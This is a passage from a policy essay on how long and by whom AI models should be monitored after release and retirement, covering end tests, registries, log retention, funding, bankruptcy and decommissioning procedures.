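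The proposal by Anderljung and colleagues reverses the burden of proof by counting a year without problems in the model's favour, whereas the landfill rule would require the company to explain why problems will not appear later.

It is hard to write a test for ending the monitoring duty that a company can pass. If the company had to prove that a model could never contribute to harm, the duty would never end. Landfill operators in Illinois make this complaint about their own duties. A workable test for a hosted model might require that the company has ended all access to the model and deleted or secured its weights, and that no new harm has been reported for a set period.

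For an open-weight model, the test for ending monitoring would have to measure what the weights can do. Testers could use the best current elicitation methods to see whether the model gives meaningful help with, say, a biological weapon. They should compare the result with a fixed standard. A test of added risk could release two equally dangerous models from monitoring at once, because each adds little risk while the other is available.

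Even with a clear test for ending monitoring, some capable open-weight models might never pass. Developers might then stop publishing weights, and defenders and researchers would lose tools they use. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring only a yearly test and an address for incident reports after the default period.

### Monitoring the whole field

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should lead this monitoring and connect three kinds of information: how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Researchers and charities already expose harms but can rarely see companies' data, which a government can require companies to provide.

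Monitoring by a public office would avoid the problem of setting an end date, because the office would continue after any particular model was retired. It could notice harm that several similar models cause together, even if nobody could trace a single case to one of them. It could also follow an open-weight model whose developer had lost interest.

Public monitoring has weaknesses too. An office that relies on voluntary cooperation will learn most from the companies most willing to share, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. They note that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths only in high-income countries, which suggests the method depends on well-funded institutions. A legislature can cut the office's budget in any year. If a public office does the monitoring, a developer also has less reason to look for problems that only it could find.

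The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal that falls between monitoring each model and monitoring the field. It argues that frontier AI rules should often address a developer's activities as a whole, and that they might apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing reaches a certain threshold. A monitoring duty of this kind would cover all of a company's models, old and new, so retiring one model would not end the duty. But the duty could lapse for all of them at once if the company's spending fell below the threshold, just as a fall in revenue can release a company from parts of the US state laws.

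### The same model, hosted and downloadable

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 January 2027 as a hosted service and as weights that anyone can download. Fourteen months later, on 1 March 2028, it closes the service and takes down its download page.

| End rule | Hosted model | Open-weight twin |
|---|---|---|
| Two years from release | Monitoring continues for ten months after the shutdown | Monitoring stops in January 2029 while copies keep running |
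| Life of the product | Monitoring stops in March 2028 | Monitoring stops in March 2028 if the developer's withdrawal counts, or may never stop if other people's copies count |
| Two years, then until the company shows safety | Could end in 2029 if access is closed, the weights are secure and reports of harm have stopped | Continues until tests show that the model lacks dangerous abilities, which may never happen |
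| Public monitoring of the field | The office can still receive reports, but can test the model only if someone kept the weights | The office can test the weights at any time but sees little private use |

Closing a hosted service removes most of its risk, so afterwards it mainly needs someone to receive reports of late harm. If an identical model was released for download, taking down the download page removes very little of its risk. A single end date for monitoring would therefore be too late for the hosted service or too early for the downloadable model.

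Some companies that publish weights would call it unfair to put a heavier monitoring duty on them, but much of the extra work is testing, which others who have the weights can share. Tests of the published copy would also provide evidence about the hosted version long after its developer had switched it off.

### What regulators could receive

Useful reporting depends on knowing which models exist. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases in which developers would register frontier models before release. Each entry would cover the model's size, training data, computing power, security, test results and monitoring methods, and state whether its weights are public. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year. Governments could fine developers a percentage of their turnover for not complying, and companies that use frontier models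 would have to check that the models were registered.

McKernon and colleagues would reduce paperwork by letting developers group models into families and update information only for the most capable model in each key respect. That could leave an old but popular model with an outdated entry. A registry used for monitoring would also need details missing from their summary, such as the retirement date, the person responsible for the model afterwards, and whether the company still has the weights.

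Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could ask companies that host models to report how much people use them, by sector and region. Companies that build applications could report what people use them for, such as therapy or screening CVs, and how far the AI can use tools such as a web browser. As with medical devices, a regulator could then divide reported incidents by usage to get incident rates. Companies may object that the figures would show competitors where to find customers. Governments could offer confidentiality, though Stein and colleagues warn that full secrecy in other industries has created conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

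Reports from people matter as much as automated data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than by automated monitors. The paper also recommends that organisations preserve the context of an incident, including the permissions an AI agent had, later changes to the design and the names of those who approved them. An investigator who has only the conversation may be unable to work out why the system behaved as it did.

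### Privacy and old logs

Someone investigating a harm that developed slowly would like to read conversations from years earlier, but the people who had those conversations may want the company to delete them. Removing names does not fully solve this. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's actions in an incident report could help an outsider identify the user. According to other work they cite, companies cannot legally share some logs without consent, and promises to business customers may prevent them from sharing others.

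Regulators could require companies to keep different kinds of data for different periods. A company could keep monthly totals for each version of a model for many years, because a figure such as 40,000 medical conversations in March identifies nobody. It could delete most conversations after several months but keep those connected with a reported incident under restricted access. Users could also donate their conversations to researchers, although volunteers may differ from other users.

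The drawback is that if nobody reports a harm before the deletion date, only totals will remain. Keeping everything for a decade would avoid this, but it would create a large store of intimate conversations that could be stolen or demanded by lawyers. The shorter period seems better for most hosted models.

### Tapering and restarting

Monitoring can be phased out gradually. A company might check a model every three months for two years, twice a year for the next three and once a year for five more. That makes 19 checks over ten years, compared with 40 if it kept checking every three months.

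This works well if harm is constant or falling. If harm doubles every year, the schedule has the fewest checks when they matter most, so certain events should restart the closer monitoring. Suitable events include:

- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a close relative
- a new elicitation method that greatly improves similar models on dangerous tasks
- theft of the weights
- a large rise in use, or a new use such as giving medical advice
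- a sale of the model to another company

The second event creates a practical problem, because a developer with a retired model has little reason to follow research on how to make it more dangerous. A public office could follow this research for the whole field. When a new method appeared, the office could try it on a few widely used models and, if it worked, order retests of others. That would take less work than having every developer search the same papers, and it would cover models whose developers no longer follow the research.

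### Who pays

If developers pay for monitoring their own models, the public does not have to, but developers also gain influence over how thorough the monitoring is. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality unless the incentives are right. One solution is to collect money from developers and let someone else spend it on monitoring.

New York has a limited version of this. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, the state will divide the cost of administering the law among large frontier developers. A company that fails to file its statement or correct false information can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". The money pays for an office that receives reports. It does not pay for tests of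 old models, though a legislature could extend it to cover them.

A company that closes stops making regular contributions, so lawmakers could instead collect the money at release, as some waste rules do through financial assurance. If a yearly retest by skilled staff costs $200,000, a payment of about $1.9 million, invested at 1% above inflation, would fund ten years of retests. A large developer could afford that, but a university that publishes a model might not, so the payment should depend on the model's risk or the developer's income.

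### If the developer fails or someone buys it

Bankruptcy law has rarely been applied to AI companies. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, an alert from a US law firm, describes the liquidation of the parent company of Builder.ai, an app-building start-up, as the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle. Another firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), notes that it is hard even to establish what a failed AI company owns, because its code and data may depend on other companies' datasets, model weights and services.

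A trustee who liquidates an AI company has to raise money for its creditors, and the model's weights and logs may be among the most valuable things for sale. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* reports that investors now look for failed companies' internal messages and customer records to use as training data. The same files are evidence for a regulator. If a buyer takes only the weights, there may be nobody left who can explain how the model behaved.

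Under US law, if a company plans to sell personal information in a way that breaks its own privacy policy, the court may appoint a privacy ombudsman to assess the sale. The ombudsman cannot block the sale, but the court must consider the ombudsman's report. There is no equivalent for safety, so a court could approve the sale of a dangerous model to the highest bidder without hearing from anyone about whether the bidder could keep it secure.

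Spencer Fane describes two complications that could also affect monitoring. First, some owners of training data can cancel their licences when a company becomes insolvent, and courts have not decided whether the model then becomes unlawful to use. If it does, even keeping a copy for safety tests might need special permission. Second, internal archives mix useful messages with confidential legal advice and other companies' trade secrets, so a trustee cannot simply hand everything to a regulator. A developer could avoid the second problem by keeping its test results, incident records and safety decisions in a separate archive from the start.

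The law could transfer monitoring duties to whoever acquires the weights, as duties to study a medical device generally pass to a manufacturer's new owner. If no buyer will accept the duties, the bankruptcy trustee could delete the weights or transfer them to a public custodian. Creditors would lose money if a model could not be sold freely, and lenders might charge AI companies more. These costs seem justified for a model that could help someone carry out a large attack, but not for one that writes advertising copy.

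### A closing procedure

Some proposals already call for AI systems to be retired in an orderly way. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which offers a way to score countries' rules, gives its highest mark for decommissioning only if the rules cover data retention, model updates and system retirement. The description of that mark does not mention checking for harm after retirement, so a country could earn it even if its rules let monitoring stop the day a system is retired.

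Frimpong's protocol goes further. An organisation would record why it withdrew a system, archive its outputs and decision logs, and review incidents and near misses. It would then check whether bad data or habits persisted, give affected people a way to challenge past decisions, and name an officer responsible for the remaining risk. The protocol is for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, but a model's developer could adapt it. The developer's closing procedure would need to include a final risk report, arrangements for the weights and records, a contact for incidents and a named successor.

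The final risk report would describe what the model could do in the best current tests, which safeguards failed, what incidents occurred and which questions remained open. It should state how many people used each version, so that later investigators can judge how common a harm was. Anthropic's post-deployment reports come close to this, but a short second report two years later could cover harms that took time to appear.

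A monitoring duty needs an explicit rule about keeping the model's weights. The ten-year duty for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act's *Article 18* covers only documents. As *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out, the Act's record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep the exact model version, its weights or a working way to run it. An investigator in the ninth year might therefore have a complete description of a model but no way to test it. The procedure for ending monitoring could require the company to keep the weights offline, with the software needed to run them, for a set period. If a model is too dangerous to store, the company could run a final set of tests and then delete it.

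*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* adds points to consider from NIST's guidance on generative AI, including data leaks after the shutdown, other systems that depend on the model, and users' emotional attachment to it. The reaction to GPT-4o's removal shows why emotional attachment belongs on the list. A company could give attached users longer notice and tell them where to find help.

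The public has to be able to reach a developer's contact for incidents. New York requires large developers to name three contacts, but only for inquiries from government bodies, and the state will not publish their details. A bereaved family therefore could not use that channel, though a coroner could through the state. Keeping an address working for five years after a model is retired would cost very little, but someone would have to read the messages.

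The successor is the person or organisation that takes over these tasks if the company cannot continue. It might be a parent company, a paid custodian or a public office, and it should agree to the role in advance. For an open-weight model, the successor could keep the final report online, collect reports of misuse and arrange for someone to test the weights again, but it could not control the copies.

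Frimpong doubts that companies would adopt such a procedure voluntarily, because it requires them to write down evidence that others could use against them in court. A company that documented its failures honestly would take on a legal risk that its competitors avoided. Large customers such as banks and hospitals could make the procedure a condition of their contracts, and regulators could require it by law. Frimpong also recommends some legal protection for honest disclosure, similar to what encourages pilots to report mistakes. Without it, the companies with the least to hide would be the most willing to take part. But the protection would have to be narrow, because the families now suing over GPT-4o would need the same records to prove their cases.
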